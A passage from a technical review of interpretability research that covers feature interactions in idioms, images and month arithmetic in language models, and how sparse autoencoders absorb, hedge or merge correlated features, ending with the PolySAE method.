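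The reverse experiment provides stronger evidence. Oh and colleagues copied the outputs of the early feedforward layers and 20 selected attention heads from the idiom into the sentence about kicking a container. On average, the figurative probability rose by 0.17 and the literal probability fell by 0.29. Copying random components changed both by less than 0.01. The effect varied greatly between idioms, with a standard deviation of 0.49 for the figurative probability.

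The literal meaning survives this process. In one test, Oh and colleagues replaced the activations at "kick the bucket" with those for "die", but restored the original activation at "because". This removed the literal meaning from any route that bypasses "because", and the literal probability fell by as much as 0.25. Using the activations for "kick the container" instead removed the figurative meaning from the same routes, and the figurative probability fell by at most 0.10. The literal meaning therefore seems to reach the prediction mainly by a direct route, while the activation at "because" carries more of the figurative meaning.

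An idiom thus seems to gain its own meaning without losing the meanings of its words, whereas the probes of Feucht and colleagues suggested that names overwrite their parts. The difference may arise because Oh and colleagues chose idioms with a plausible literal meaning. The literal meaning of "bucket" may still matter to the text that follows "kick the bucket", while the meaning of "star" rarely matters after "Star Wars".

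Models may also use some of the same components to process different idioms. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, identified attention heads that are active for many idioms, and found that earlier processing strengthens the attention between an idiom's tokens. Such a general mechanism could link the words together, but the model would still have to learn each idiom's meaning separately.

Models may also work out some idioms from their words. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) reports that language models gave higher compositionality ratings, which measure how much the words hint at the meaning, to idioms they interpreted correctly than to those they got wrong. For English idioms, the gap was 0.715 points on a five-point scale for Qwen2.5-32B. But a known idiom can seem more transparent than an unknown one, so the models might have rated some idioms higher because they already knew the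 meanings.

### Images with two objects

A natural test for images is whether the representation of a scene equals the sum of the representations of its objects. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) used the image model ViT-B/16 to represent a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the first two vectors was close to the third, and the same was true for photographs of a dog, a cat, and the two together. Over ten further examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the pixels of the images gave no significant improvement (p ≈ 0.88).

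The baseline is easy to exceed, however, because it is the similarity between the two separate objects. Suppose the vectors for the elephant and the ball have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each has a similarity of 0.6 with the vector for the scene. Their sum then has a similarity of 2 × 0.6 / √(2 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.69 with the scene, well above the baseline of 0.5. But 52% of the scene vector's squared length (1 − 0.69²) lies outside the direction of the sum and could contain a large interaction. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so the test gives the same result for a sum and an average.

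Klindt and colleagues also describe attributes as additive. In their example, the vector for an elephant, plus the vector for a pink ball, minus the vector for a ball, is close to the vector for a pink elephant. This suggests that "pink" adds the same vector to any object. If this rule and the rule for scenes both held exactly, an elephant with a pink ball would have the same representation as a pink elephant with a ball, because both would be the sum of "elephant", "pink" and "ball". As with the coloured shapes earlier, the model needs an interaction between attribute and object, or some other form of binding, to tell the two scenes apart.

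The examples with an elephant and a ball cannot show whether the model represents which object is pink, because a small interaction could identify the pink object while hardly affecting the cosine similarities. A better test would compare the vectors for the two scenes above directly. If the difference between them depends only on which object is pink, and remains consistent across backgrounds and positions, the model has represented the binding. Even if the vector for the whole image fails this test, the model could represent the binding elsewhere, since an image transformer also has separate activations for different patches of the picture.

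Klindt and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for additivity. They assume that a list of hidden variables generates each image, and that one can recover this list from the network's representation. One variable might be 1 if an elephant is present and 0 if not. They prove that, under further conditions on what the network learns, the representation is a linear function of the list.

The theorem does not imply that the representation is additive in "pink", "elephant" and "ball". A list that recorded only whether these three things were present would be the same for both scenes, so it could not determine which image to generate. The list must therefore include a variable like "the elephant is pink". The representation can be linear in that variable and still have an interaction between colour and object, just as a separate direction for "Starbucks" is compatible with the linear representation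 hypothesis.

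## Relations between tokens in calendar and clock tasks

Prompts about months can cover every combination, and arithmetic determines the correct answer, so a researcher knows in advance which interactions a model needs. Arora and colleagues used such prompts to test which interactions a model relies on and which appear just because several months are present. It is hard to calculate an exact interaction between the objects in a scene, because photographs rarely show every combination of objects equally often.

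Each prompt gives two dates without stating the interval between them, and the model must apply that interval to a third date. For example, a conference is scheduled "between January 13 and March 13", the same length of time as "between May 13 and", so the correct next token is "July". If the three months are A, B and C, the interval is B − A and the answer is C + B − A, both modulo 12.

Arora and colleagues ran every combination of months in ten versions of the prompt, with different names, events and dates. With repeated months left out, Llama-3.1-8B ranked the correct month first in 62.2% of prompts and among its top three in 85.4%. Three random guesses would include the correct month 25% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiments on six other models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and with weekdays, musical notes and hours (Llama models only). Their most detailed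 results are for months in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0.

### Where the interval and the answer can appear

In the variance decomposition of the last token's activation, averaging over A or B removes the interval, so a vector that depends only on the interval must lie in the interaction of A and B. Trigonometry gives the same result. If the months are points on a circle, 30 degrees apart, one coordinate of the interval is

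cos(30°(B − A)) = cos(30°A) cos(30°B) + sin(30°A) sin(30°B)

The right side multiplies coordinates of A by coordinates of B, and no sum of separate contributions can replace these products.

The answer requires all three months. If any two of A, B and C are fixed, each possible answer occurs exactly once as the third runs through the year. Therefore, after subtracting its average, a vector that depends only on the answer lies entirely in the three-way interaction.

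A model that always answers correctly must have a three-way term by its last layer. Its final readout is linear, apart from a rescaling that does not change the order of the scores. Without a three-way term, the correct month's score before rescaling would on average equal the mean score of all twelve months, so it could not always be the highest. The experiments are therefore more useful for finding when this term appears, and whether the model works out the interval first, than for finding whether it exists.

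### A Fourier test

To test whether an interaction depends only on the interval between months A and B, Arora and colleagues break the interaction into waves. Each wave completes k_A cycles as A runs through the year and k_B cycles as B does. Moving both months forward by one doesn't change the interval, but it changes the wave unless k_A + k_B is a multiple of 12. The test score is the share of the interaction's squared size that comes from waves meeting this condition.

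A pairwise interaction can contain 11 × 11 = 121 waves, and 11 of them meet the condition, so a random interaction would score about 11/121 = 0.09. For the three-way term, 11 of 1,331 waves meet the matching condition, so the chance level is 0.008. The product cos(30°A) cos(30°B) scores 0.5, because half of it is a wave in B − A and half is a wave in A + B.

An interaction can score high without containing everything the task needs. For example, the wave cos(30°(B − A)) scores 1 but has the same value for two months forward and two months back. The score also does not measure size, so the researchers separately measured each term's share of the total variance.

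All three pairwise terms had high scores in the middle layers. The interaction of A and B peaked as a share of the variance at layer 15 and began to fall around layers 17 and 18, where the three-way term grew sharply and came to depend on the answer.

### From the interval to the answer

To find out which terms the model uses, Arora and colleagues changed the last token's activation in one layer at a time and let the later layers run normally. They either removed one interaction or kept only that interaction and the overall mean.

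| Interaction | Effect of removing it on top-three accuracy | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Largest drop around layers 15–17 | Preserves accuracy until about layer 17 |
| A, B and C | Sharp drop after layer 17 | Raises accuracy above the unmodified model after layer 17 |
| B and C, or C and A | Little change at any layer | Accuracy falls sharply from about layer 15 |

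The model can answer from the interaction of A and B, which leaves out C, because the earlier tokens are unchanged and later layers can still retrieve C from them. To account for this recovery, the researchers also ran a baseline that kept only the mean. Keeping the three-way term was no better than this baseline before layer 17, but it was much better in later layers.

The three-way term also depends on the earlier interaction of A and B. When the researchers removed that interaction at layer 15, the three-way term no longer grew sharply at layer 18. It recovered some of its dependence on the answer in later layers, but remained much smaller than normal.

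The researchers used steering to test whether the model uses the interval itself. They averaged the interaction of A and B over all pairs with the same interval to get one vector per interval. In the conference example, subtracting the two-month vector and adding the six-month vector should change the answer from July to November. Such changes raised the score of the shifted answer most at layers 15 to 17. From layer 18, steering worked with vectors for the answer instead. Steering gives stronger evidence than removal alone, because general damage to the activation would not favour one particular wrong month.

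The improvement from keeping only the three-way term suggests that other parts of the activation interfere with the answer in the last layers, as Arora and colleagues propose. For instance, a separate effect of B might favour repeating B, though they did not identify the source of the interference. Keeping only this term is not a practical way to make a model more accurate, because isolating it requires knowing all three months and running the whole grid of prompts.

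The interval also transfers between months and hours. Removing the interaction of A and B from the month prompts lowered accuracy, and substituting the interaction from matching hour prompts restored it. In the Llama models, this substitution raised accuracy above normal, while the reverse transfer, from months to hours, lowered it. The three-way term transferred much less reliably, perhaps because an answer has to be a particular month or hour, while an interval of two can apply to either.

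The three-way term transferred better between the two domains when the researchers first fitted a rotation between them on 70% of the prompt versions. They tested the rotation on new names and dates but not on new months or hours, so it may only match the twelve answers in one domain to the twelve in the other. The improvement shows that the two arrangements have similar shapes, but not that they use the same code.

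### Structure without the task

The most informative controls keep the months but remove the need to compare them. One prompt mentions A and B as before but then asks for the month after C. Another lists talks in months A, B and C and asks for the month of the second talk. A third control keeps the original wording but replaces the months with twelve fruits, which have no natural order.

In both controls with months, the pairwise interactions still depended strongly on the interval between the two months, although these interactions made up only a small share of the variance. The interval can therefore appear in an activation even when the answer needs only one of the months. Arora and colleagues conclude that tokens appearing together can be enough to produce this structure.

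The circular arrangement of months could explain these interactions. The similarity between two points on a circle depends only on the distance between them, so any component that responds to the similarity of two months will produce an interaction that depends on their interval, even if it calculates nothing for the task. Since the circle can arise from co-occurrence in text, some of this non-additive structure may come indirectly from the statistics of word pairs.

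The controls change which tokens occur together in a prompt but not the training text, so they do not test this last step. Arora and colleagues describe their result as consistent with Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the circle. Establishing the origin would require training models on text with altered month statistics and then measuring the interactions.

In the original task, the geometry alone could also be misleading, because it suggests that the model calculates three intervals when the task needs only one. The interactions of B with C and of C with A depended strongly on their intervals, but removing these interactions hardly affected the answers.

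Part of the difference could be due to the lengths of the interaction vectors. For one version of the prompt at layer 15, their average length over the eleven nonzero intervals was 3.3 for A and B, 1.2 for B and C, and 1.7 for C and A. Removing a shorter vector would tend to do less damage whatever it represented. Removing vectors of equal length would give a fairer comparison.

The three-way term, by contrast, was close to zero in all three controls, both in size and in its dependence on C + B − A, so the presence of three months is not enough to produce its structure. However, the answer in each month control depends on only one month. Asking which of the three months comes latest in the year would be a stricter control, because the answer would depend on all three but the model would not need to compute an interval.

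In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the same model's circle of weekdays also lacks an expected use. They tested whether positions between two days represent the time of day. Early times moved the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

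Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but moving it equally far off the circle, in the direction that distinguishes late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each weekday and rapidly between weekdays. They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than points on a continuous ring.

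The intervals in the study of months could also be separate states. The Fourier score is the share of an interaction that remains after averaging over all pairs with the same interval. Twelve tight clusters would therefore score 1 in any arrangement, even if the cluster for three months were far from those for two and four.

### Averages over one kind of prompt

Each interaction is an average over a set of prompts. The vector for January and March, for example, averages over all values of C, so it cannot show whether the model represents their interval differently when C is December. The averages also combine prompts the model answers correctly with prompts it gets wrong. If the model solves some combinations by another method, the average could hide it.

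All seven models showed an earlier pairwise stage and a later three-way stage, though the change was more gradual in the Gemma models. However, Arora and colleagues chose wording for each model and subject that let the model answer with the next token. They also studied only the last token. If a model calculates the interval at the position of B and copies it to the end, the experiments would show where the interval arrives rather than where the model calculates it.

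The task also has two advantages over phrases. Every pairing of its parts is valid, and a formula gives the relation between them. Most pairings of "star" with another word are not names, and no formula predicts what the interaction for "Starbucks" should contain. Success with months shows that a model can build and use a non-additive feature, but not how often it does so in ordinary text.

### Addition in the same model

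*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler task in Llama-3.1-8B in which the prompt states the interval, as in "What month is six months after August?" Karkada and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that circular representations help models with such problems. A model could, for example, rotate August by six steps. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

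The model's errors are one sign that it doesn't treat the months purely as a circle. It was right every time when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger and the answer crossed from December to January. On a circle, that crossing should be no harder than any other step, because a circle has no beginning.

Copying activations between tasks gives more direct evidence. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to output "February". When they copied from the question about August into an unrelated sum, it tended to output 14 or 114. Across all month questions, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never output a month. Sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though both correspond to March.

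Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The table gives accuracy for intervals of up to one full cycle and for sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

| Task | Unmodified | The 28 neurons set to zero | All other neurons in the layer set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
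| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Ordinary addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

These neurons are well suited to computing interactions because each multiplies two readouts of the activation, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. In about 17 of the 28, one readout responds mainly to the starting month, day or hour, and the other to the interval. The formula for the cosine of an interval requires products of this kind. But the neurons' outputs have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps, which suit decimal numbers, rather than a period of 12. A circle of answers first appears at the last token in layers 22 to 25.

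The timing matches the results of Arora and colleagues. In the simpler task, the interval reaches the last token at layer 15, the starting month arrives next, and the sum appears at layer 18. When the model has to infer the interval, the interaction of A and B is largest at layer 15, and the three-way term overtakes it around layer 18. A shared code for numbers could also explain why intervals transfer from hours to months.

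Nobody has shown that the two tasks use the same addition step. Arora and colleagues did not examine individual neurons, and Feucht and colleagues left out questions about the distance between two months, so we do not know how the model obtains the interval from A and B. Setting the 28 neurons to zero in the task with three months would test whether the tasks share this step. One could also compare prompts whose sums are 2 and 14. If the model adds in base 10, their three-way terms should differ at layer 18, even though both answers are February.

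## What sparse autoencoders do with combined and correlated features

Arora and colleagues could isolate each interaction between months because they knew the parts in advance and ran every combination. For ordinary text, researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need a list of parts. But its training loss can lead it to merge features that the model represents separately, and can hide whether the model represents a brand name instead of its parts or in addition to them.

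### A separate latent or an error

In the earlier example, the activations are (1, 0, 0) for "star", (0, 1, 0) for "bucks" and (1, 1, 1) for both. If an autoencoder's dictionary has only the first two directions, the closest it can get to (1, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 0), because every weighted sum of those directions has a zero in the third coordinate. The brand component therefore stays in the reconstruction error unless the dictionary has another latent for it or the decoder has product terms. Changing the strengths of the parts can reproduce an interaction only if it lies in the space they span, and most of the interaction that Houghton and colleagues measured lay outside that space.

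The extra latent could have the direction (0, 0, 1) and be active alongside the other two, or it could have the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 and replace them. Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, so the choice depends on the sparsity penalty. A common penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths, with every direction fixed at length 1. The strengths sum to 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 in the first option and √3, or about 1.73, in the second. The penalty is therefore lower when the extra latent replaces the other two, even though this activation is the sum of "star", "bucks" and a brand direction.

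Merging also reduces the penalty when there is no brand direction. If the activation for both words is (1, 1, 0), two separate latents cost 2, while one with the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 costs √2, or 1.41. The encoder can produce the required strengths with one ReLU per latent, where x₁ and x₂ are the first two coordinates:

- "star" alone: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- "bucks" alone: ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- both: √2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

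The merged latent in this example takes up a slot in the dictionary, so it is worth having only if the combination is common enough. This restriction doesn't apply if one feature never occurs without the other.

### Absorption

The word "short" always starts with S, so the feature "short" (the child) never occurs without the feature "starts with S" (the parent). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that an autoencoder can lower its penalty by adding the parent's direction to the child's latent. The parent's latent then stays inactive whenever the child is present, an effect they call feature absorption.

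Suppose the two features have orthogonal directions of length 1, and the child's latent takes over a share δ of the parent. The parent's latent then supplies only the remaining 1 − δ. The child's latent supplies a vector of length √(1 + δ²), which is also its strength.

| Share absorbed (δ) | Strength of parent's latent | Strength of child's latent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
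| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, so no term in the loss penalizes the change. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result without fixing the length of the merged direction, which lets the sparsity penalty fall from 2 to 1.

They also trained autoencoders with four latents on artificial activations, each the sum of up to four orthogonal features. One feature was present in 25% of the activations and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the second feature's latent absorbed the first feature's direction. The activations were purely additive, so the latent combined the two features entirely because of the correlation and the training loss.

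Weaker correlations caused partial absorption. When the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time, the parent's latent had a strength of 0.67 if both were present and 1 if the parent was alone. Absorption was also partial when the parent's strength varied, because a single latent with a fixed direction cannot adjust the two features separately.

In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. It did not activate on "short", although a linear probe could recover the first letter from the model's activation and the model could spell the word. A latent for "short" activated instead. Its direction was about a fifth as aligned with the probe as the main S latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" feature.

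To test whether the model used this contribution, they removed the "short" latent and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. It fell much more than when they removed any other latent. The drop disappeared when they first deleted the probe's direction from the latent, so the model was relying on the absorbed part.

They then measured absorption for all 26 letters. The rate is the share of words for which four conditions hold:

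- The probe identifies the first letter correctly.
- Every latent for that letter is silent.
- The latent whose removal does the most damage is at least slightly aligned with the probe.
- Its effect exceeds that of the next latent by a fixed margin.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the letter's own latent is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has moved the letter information to another token.

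### Hedging

A dictionary can also mix features because it is too small. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an autoencoder with fewer latents than underlying features merges parts of correlated features. The reconstruction error causes this mixing, not the sparsity penalty, and the mixing is worse in narrower dictionaries.

Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent, which has strength 1 whenever the parent is present. The parent occurs in 25% of the inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent, so the child is present in a fifth of the inputs that activate the latent. If the latent's direction is the parent's alone, the squared error is 1 when the child is present and 0 when the parent occurs alone, for an average of 0.2 over these inputs. Adding 0.2 of the child's direction introduces a small error when the parent occurs alone but lowers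 the average to 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16.

In general, the best amount of a second feature to add to such a latent is the second feature's frequency when the first is present minus its frequency when the first is absent. The difference is zero for independent features, because the decoder's constant term can supply the second feature's average. It is negative for features that occur together less often than chance would predict.

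Absorption adds the parent's direction to the child's latent, and the parent's latent stops responding to some examples of the parent feature. Hedging can add some of the child's direction to the parent's latent. A wider dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons sparse autoencoders consistently do worse than supervised methods.

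### Latents that occur together

If every latent represented a separate, independent feature, pairs of latents would activate together only as often as chance predicts. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested this in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. For GPT-2 Small, they compared seven dictionaries for the same layer, with 768 to 49,152 latents each.

For each pair of latents, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, prevents a latent that is active almost everywhere from appearing closely related to all the others. They linked every pair in a graph, then removed weak links until the largest connected group had at most 200 latents. Most latents ended up with no links, and a small fraction formed clusters.

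Co-occurrence rates varied more than chance predicts, with many pairs of latents occurring together less often than expected and some more often. In wider dictionaries, pairs that occurred together more often than expected were less common, clusters were smaller, and a smaller share of latents belonged to a cluster. Cluster sizes are not strictly comparable across widths, because the procedure limits the size of the largest cluster instead of using the same cut-off for every dictionary.

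Co-occurrence also falls partly because a wider dictionary has many more possible pairs of latents, while the number of latents active on a token levelled off at around 30 in GPT-2 Small. The decline in pairs that co-occur more often than chance would predict is therefore more informative than the decline in the overall co-occurrence rate.

Clarke and colleagues distinguished two kinds of cluster by reading the texts that activated them. In the first kind, which they call composition, a mixture of latents has its own definite meaning. For example, one cluster in Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It has a latent for "some of" and another for "all of", and both are active for "most of". Their relative strength varies with the quantity, so the "some of" latent is stronger for "many of" and the "all of" latent is stronger for "almost all of".

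In a cluster of latents for the days of the week in GPT-2 Small, one latent looked like a second detector for "Tuesday" when examined alone. Examining the latents together showed that it was also active with those for other days, where it indicated that no space came before the word.

The second kind of cluster reflects ambiguity. GPT-2 Small has separate latents for "how" in a question and "how" expressing degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". Both are active in short passages that could be read either way, such as "how I train you".

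These classifications are plausible, but they depend on judgement because no formal test separated the two kinds. One could test them by adding words before "how" that settle its meaning. If ambiguity causes the overlap, one of the latents should stop activating, whereas "most of" should still activate both of its latents in an unambiguous sentence.

Even clear cases of composition may come from the autoencoder instead of the model. Clarke and colleagues point out that a narrow dictionary might have to combine "red" and "circle" because it has no room for a "red circle" latent. The sparsity penalty also affects how much composition appears. They found the "of" cluster in a dictionary with about 80 active latents per token. In a sparser dictionary for the same layer, with about 22, a similar cluster divided the phrases into more distinct categories with less mixing.

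### Adding an adjective

If a latent stands for a property of an object, it should stay active when the description becomes more specific, as when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel". In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (August 2026), Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested this by adding up to five compatible adjectives to each of 200 nouns. They placed each phrase after "This is a" and recorded which latents were active on the noun.

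Putting adjectives before a noun typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the latents that were active for the noun alone. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and with depth, and in later layers a single adjective removed about half of those latents. The results were similar in models from four families, with up to 27 billion parameters.

For comparison, Bolik and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial activations made by adding known feature directions. They checked whether the latents active for two features together were the same as those active for either one alone. With a wide enough dictionary, agreement was usually between 0.8 and 1 (perfect), so an autoencoder can preserve the latents of the parts when its input is additive. But the artificial features occurred independently, and absorption arises when features are correlated. The comparison therefore does not show how many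 latents would be lost if the features were additive but correlated.

Counting latents as either active or inactive can also exaggerate the change. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer had values close to zero on the noun before the final threshold was applied. Few had strongly negative values, whereas nearly all did in Mistral 7B. The autoencoders for GPT-2 Small keep a fixed number of latents active, so any new latent displaces an old one.

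Bolik and colleagues tested two explanations:

- Interference from the adjective's direction could push other latents below their thresholds. Adding random dictionary directions to the activation produced losses of a similar size in some layers, but did not reproduce the increase with depth.
- A more specific latent could absorb a general one. The losses were also large in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train several nested dictionaries at once to reduce absorption.

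They conclude that neither explanation is sufficient, though both could contribute.

Some of the loss could also reflect an appropriate change in the model's representation of the noun. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes directly after "a", and a latent that detects this should switch off when "yellow" comes between them. The largest loss usually occurred with the first adjective, which fits this explanation. Replacing the adjective with a word that adds little meaning, as in "This is a certain shovel", would show how much of the loss comes from the change in word order and grammar.

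### Overlap weighted by use

Two latents with similar directions cannot interfere with each other if they are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, proposed a measure in September 2026 that takes this into account. The effective interference between latents i and j is

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ

Here ρ is the dot product of two latents' directions, π is the share of inputs on which both are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two latents with a dot product of 0.5 that are never active together have an effective interference of zero. If the dot product is only 0.1, but both are active on 20% of inputs and M is 4, their effective interference is 0.08.

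The average squared length of the reconstruction, leaving out the constant term, equals the sum of the latents' separate contributions plus twice the sum of Iᵢⱼ over all pairs. Positive interference therefore makes the reconstruction longer, but not necessarily more accurate. Iᵢⱼ measures overlap between additive contributions and is not an interaction term.

Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of autoencoder on the same layer of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents. The most restricted version used the same unit-length directions to read the activation and to rebuild it, with no added constants in the encoder. Other versions added constants, let the encoder rescale its readouts, or gave the encoder its own directions.

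As the restricted versions trained, the overall overlap between directions rose, while the effective interference fell from an early peak. Latents that were often active together became closer to orthogonal, and most of the remaining overlap was between latents that were rarely active together. In the less restricted versions, more of the latents that were often active together had positively aligned directions.

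The encoder with separate directions can tolerate such overlap for the same reason the probe (1, −0.75) could read "cat" without interference from "happy". In this version, the absolute values of the positive and negative interference added up to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's squared length, but the net contribution after cancellation was 15–25%. Prieto and colleagues found that correlated words can share directions constructively in a model's own compression. Here the model's activations were the same across versions, so the differences came from the autoencoders.

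Effective interference cannot reliably detect absorption. In the parent-child example, this interference equals δ(1 − δ) times the child's frequency. It is zero before absorption, when the directions are orthogonal, and zero again after full absorption, when the latents are never active together. Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge that identifying absorption requires other evidence.

### Three possible origins of a combined latent

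Suppose a dictionary has a latent for "Starbucks", and its latents for "star" and "bucks" are inactive when that latent is active. The model may have its own feature for the brand, the dictionary may have mixed features that tend to occur together because it had too few latents, or the sparsity penalty may have merged features that the model represents separately. The last explanation is especially hard to rule out for a name, because "Starbucks" always contains both parts, just as "short" always starts with S.

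The most direct control is to remove the parts' directions from the latent's direction. This leaves (0, 0, 0.58) for the latent (1, 1, 1)/√3, which adding the parts cannot produce, but nothing for (1, 1, 0)/√2. One can then remove only the remainder from the activation and measure whether the output changes, much as Chanin and colleagues deleted the probe's direction from the "short" latent.

The directions for the parts should come from a balanced set of prompts or from separate probes, not from the dictionary's own latents for "star" and "bucks", which absorption or hedging may already have changed. Even a clear remainder needs checking, because it could be a separate feature, such as "coffee", that usually accompanies the name. Prompts about coffee that do not mention the brand would reveal this.

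Training new dictionaries on the same model gives further evidence. The table shows what each explanation would predict.

| Control | Model's own brand feature | Mixing in a narrow dictionary | Merging by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the parts' directions | A remainder is left | Little is left, unless another feature is mixed in | Little is left |
| Widen the dictionary | Some latent for the brand remains | The features separate | The merging remains or gets worse |
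| Weaken the penalty | Some latent for the brand remains | The mixing remains | The features separate |
| Make the parts occur independently | Some latent for the brand remains | The mixing declines | The merging declines |

The explanations can also apply together. A model may add a direction for the brand to the directions for its two parts, and the sparsity penalty may then lead the autoencoder to merge all three into one latent. In the dictionary, the brand would appear to replace its parts, although a probe could still find "star" in the activation.

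The last control in the table is often impossible with real text. For example, no instance of "short" starts with a letter other than "s". Researchers can avoid this problem by making artificial activations from sums of known directions, with the same frequencies and correlations as in real text. They can then train the same kind of autoencoder on these activations and count the combined latents. Because the activations have no interactions, the count measures how many such latents correlation and the training loss produce on their own.

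None of these controls explains why the model has a brand feature, because they all leave the language model unchanged. As with the months, testing whether the feature comes from co-occurrence would require retraining the model on altered text, in which "star", "bucks" and "latte" occur together less often.

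## Dictionaries that include feature interactions

A decoder that can multiply latents can represent "Starbucks" without a separate latent, by keeping the latents for the parts and producing the brand component from their product. Several recent methods use products this way, but a product that helps an autoencoder reconstruct activations may not be one the language model computes.

### How PolySAE rebuilds an activation

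In PolySAE, Koromilas and colleagues keep the usual linear encoder of a sparse autoencoder and change only the decoder, which calculates

rebuilt activation = b + y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃

Here b is a constant vector and y₁ is the usual weighted sum of directions. The quadratic term y₂ has a direction for each pair of latents, multiplied by the product of their strengths, and the cubic term y₃ does the same for groups of three. The numbers λ₂ and λ₃ are learned, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

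In the earlier example, the activations were (1, 0, 0) for "star", (0, 1, 0) for "bucks" and (1, 1, 1) for both. A decoder with two latents and one product term can use

z₁(1, 0, 0) + z₂(0, 1, 0) + z₁z₂(0, 0, 1)

| Strength of "star" | Strength of "bucks" | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | 1 | (2, 1, 2) |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 2, 4) |

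The first three rows are exact, although no latent stands for the brand. If we include the product, the contribution of "star" is z₁ × (1, 0, z₂), so its direction depends on how active "bucks" is, whereas each latent in an ordinary decoder has a fixed direction. In the last row, doubling both parts quadruples the brand component. This follows from using a product, and a real model need not behave this way.

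A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers, a separate direction for each pair would require about 100 billion parameters. PolySAE avoids this by projecting the latents onto 768 shared coordinates, each a weighted sum of all the latents' strengths. The linear term uses all these coordinates, the quadratic term uses the squares of the first 64, and the cubic term uses the cubes of the same 64. The result has about 3% more parameters than an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

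Squaring a shared coordinate produces the products of pairs, but also the squares of individual latents, which are not interactions, since (z₁ + z₂)² = z₁² + 2z₁z₂ + z₂². A second coordinate can cancel the squares, because (z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 4z₁z₂, but 64 coordinates cannot do this independently for 134 million pairs. The quadratic term can therefore be nonzero when only one latent is active, and the directions for different pairs cannot vary independently.

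### Better single latents, similar reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B. They used three sparsity schemes: keeping the 64 strongest latents for each token, keeping an average of 64 per token across a batch, and using the nested Matryoshka design.

They then tested how well a single latent could identify a property of a text, such as its language or the sentiment of a review. For each class, they chose the latent whose average strength differed most between texts inside and outside the class, and trained a classifier on it. The F1 score is high only if the classifier finds most examples of the class and makes few false detections. The table averages the scores over six datasets and the three schemes. The last column adds the reported gains from using five latents instead of one.

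| Model | Ordinary, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | Difference | Difference with five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

The average gain with one latent is about 8 points. With five latents, the average falls to 5.5 points, and the gain in Gemma almost disappears. In these cases, the ordinary dictionary often contained the information but spread it over several latents. The distributions of latent strengths for different classes were also two to ten times as far apart in PolySAE. This is weaker evidence, because the distance doubles if every strength doubles.

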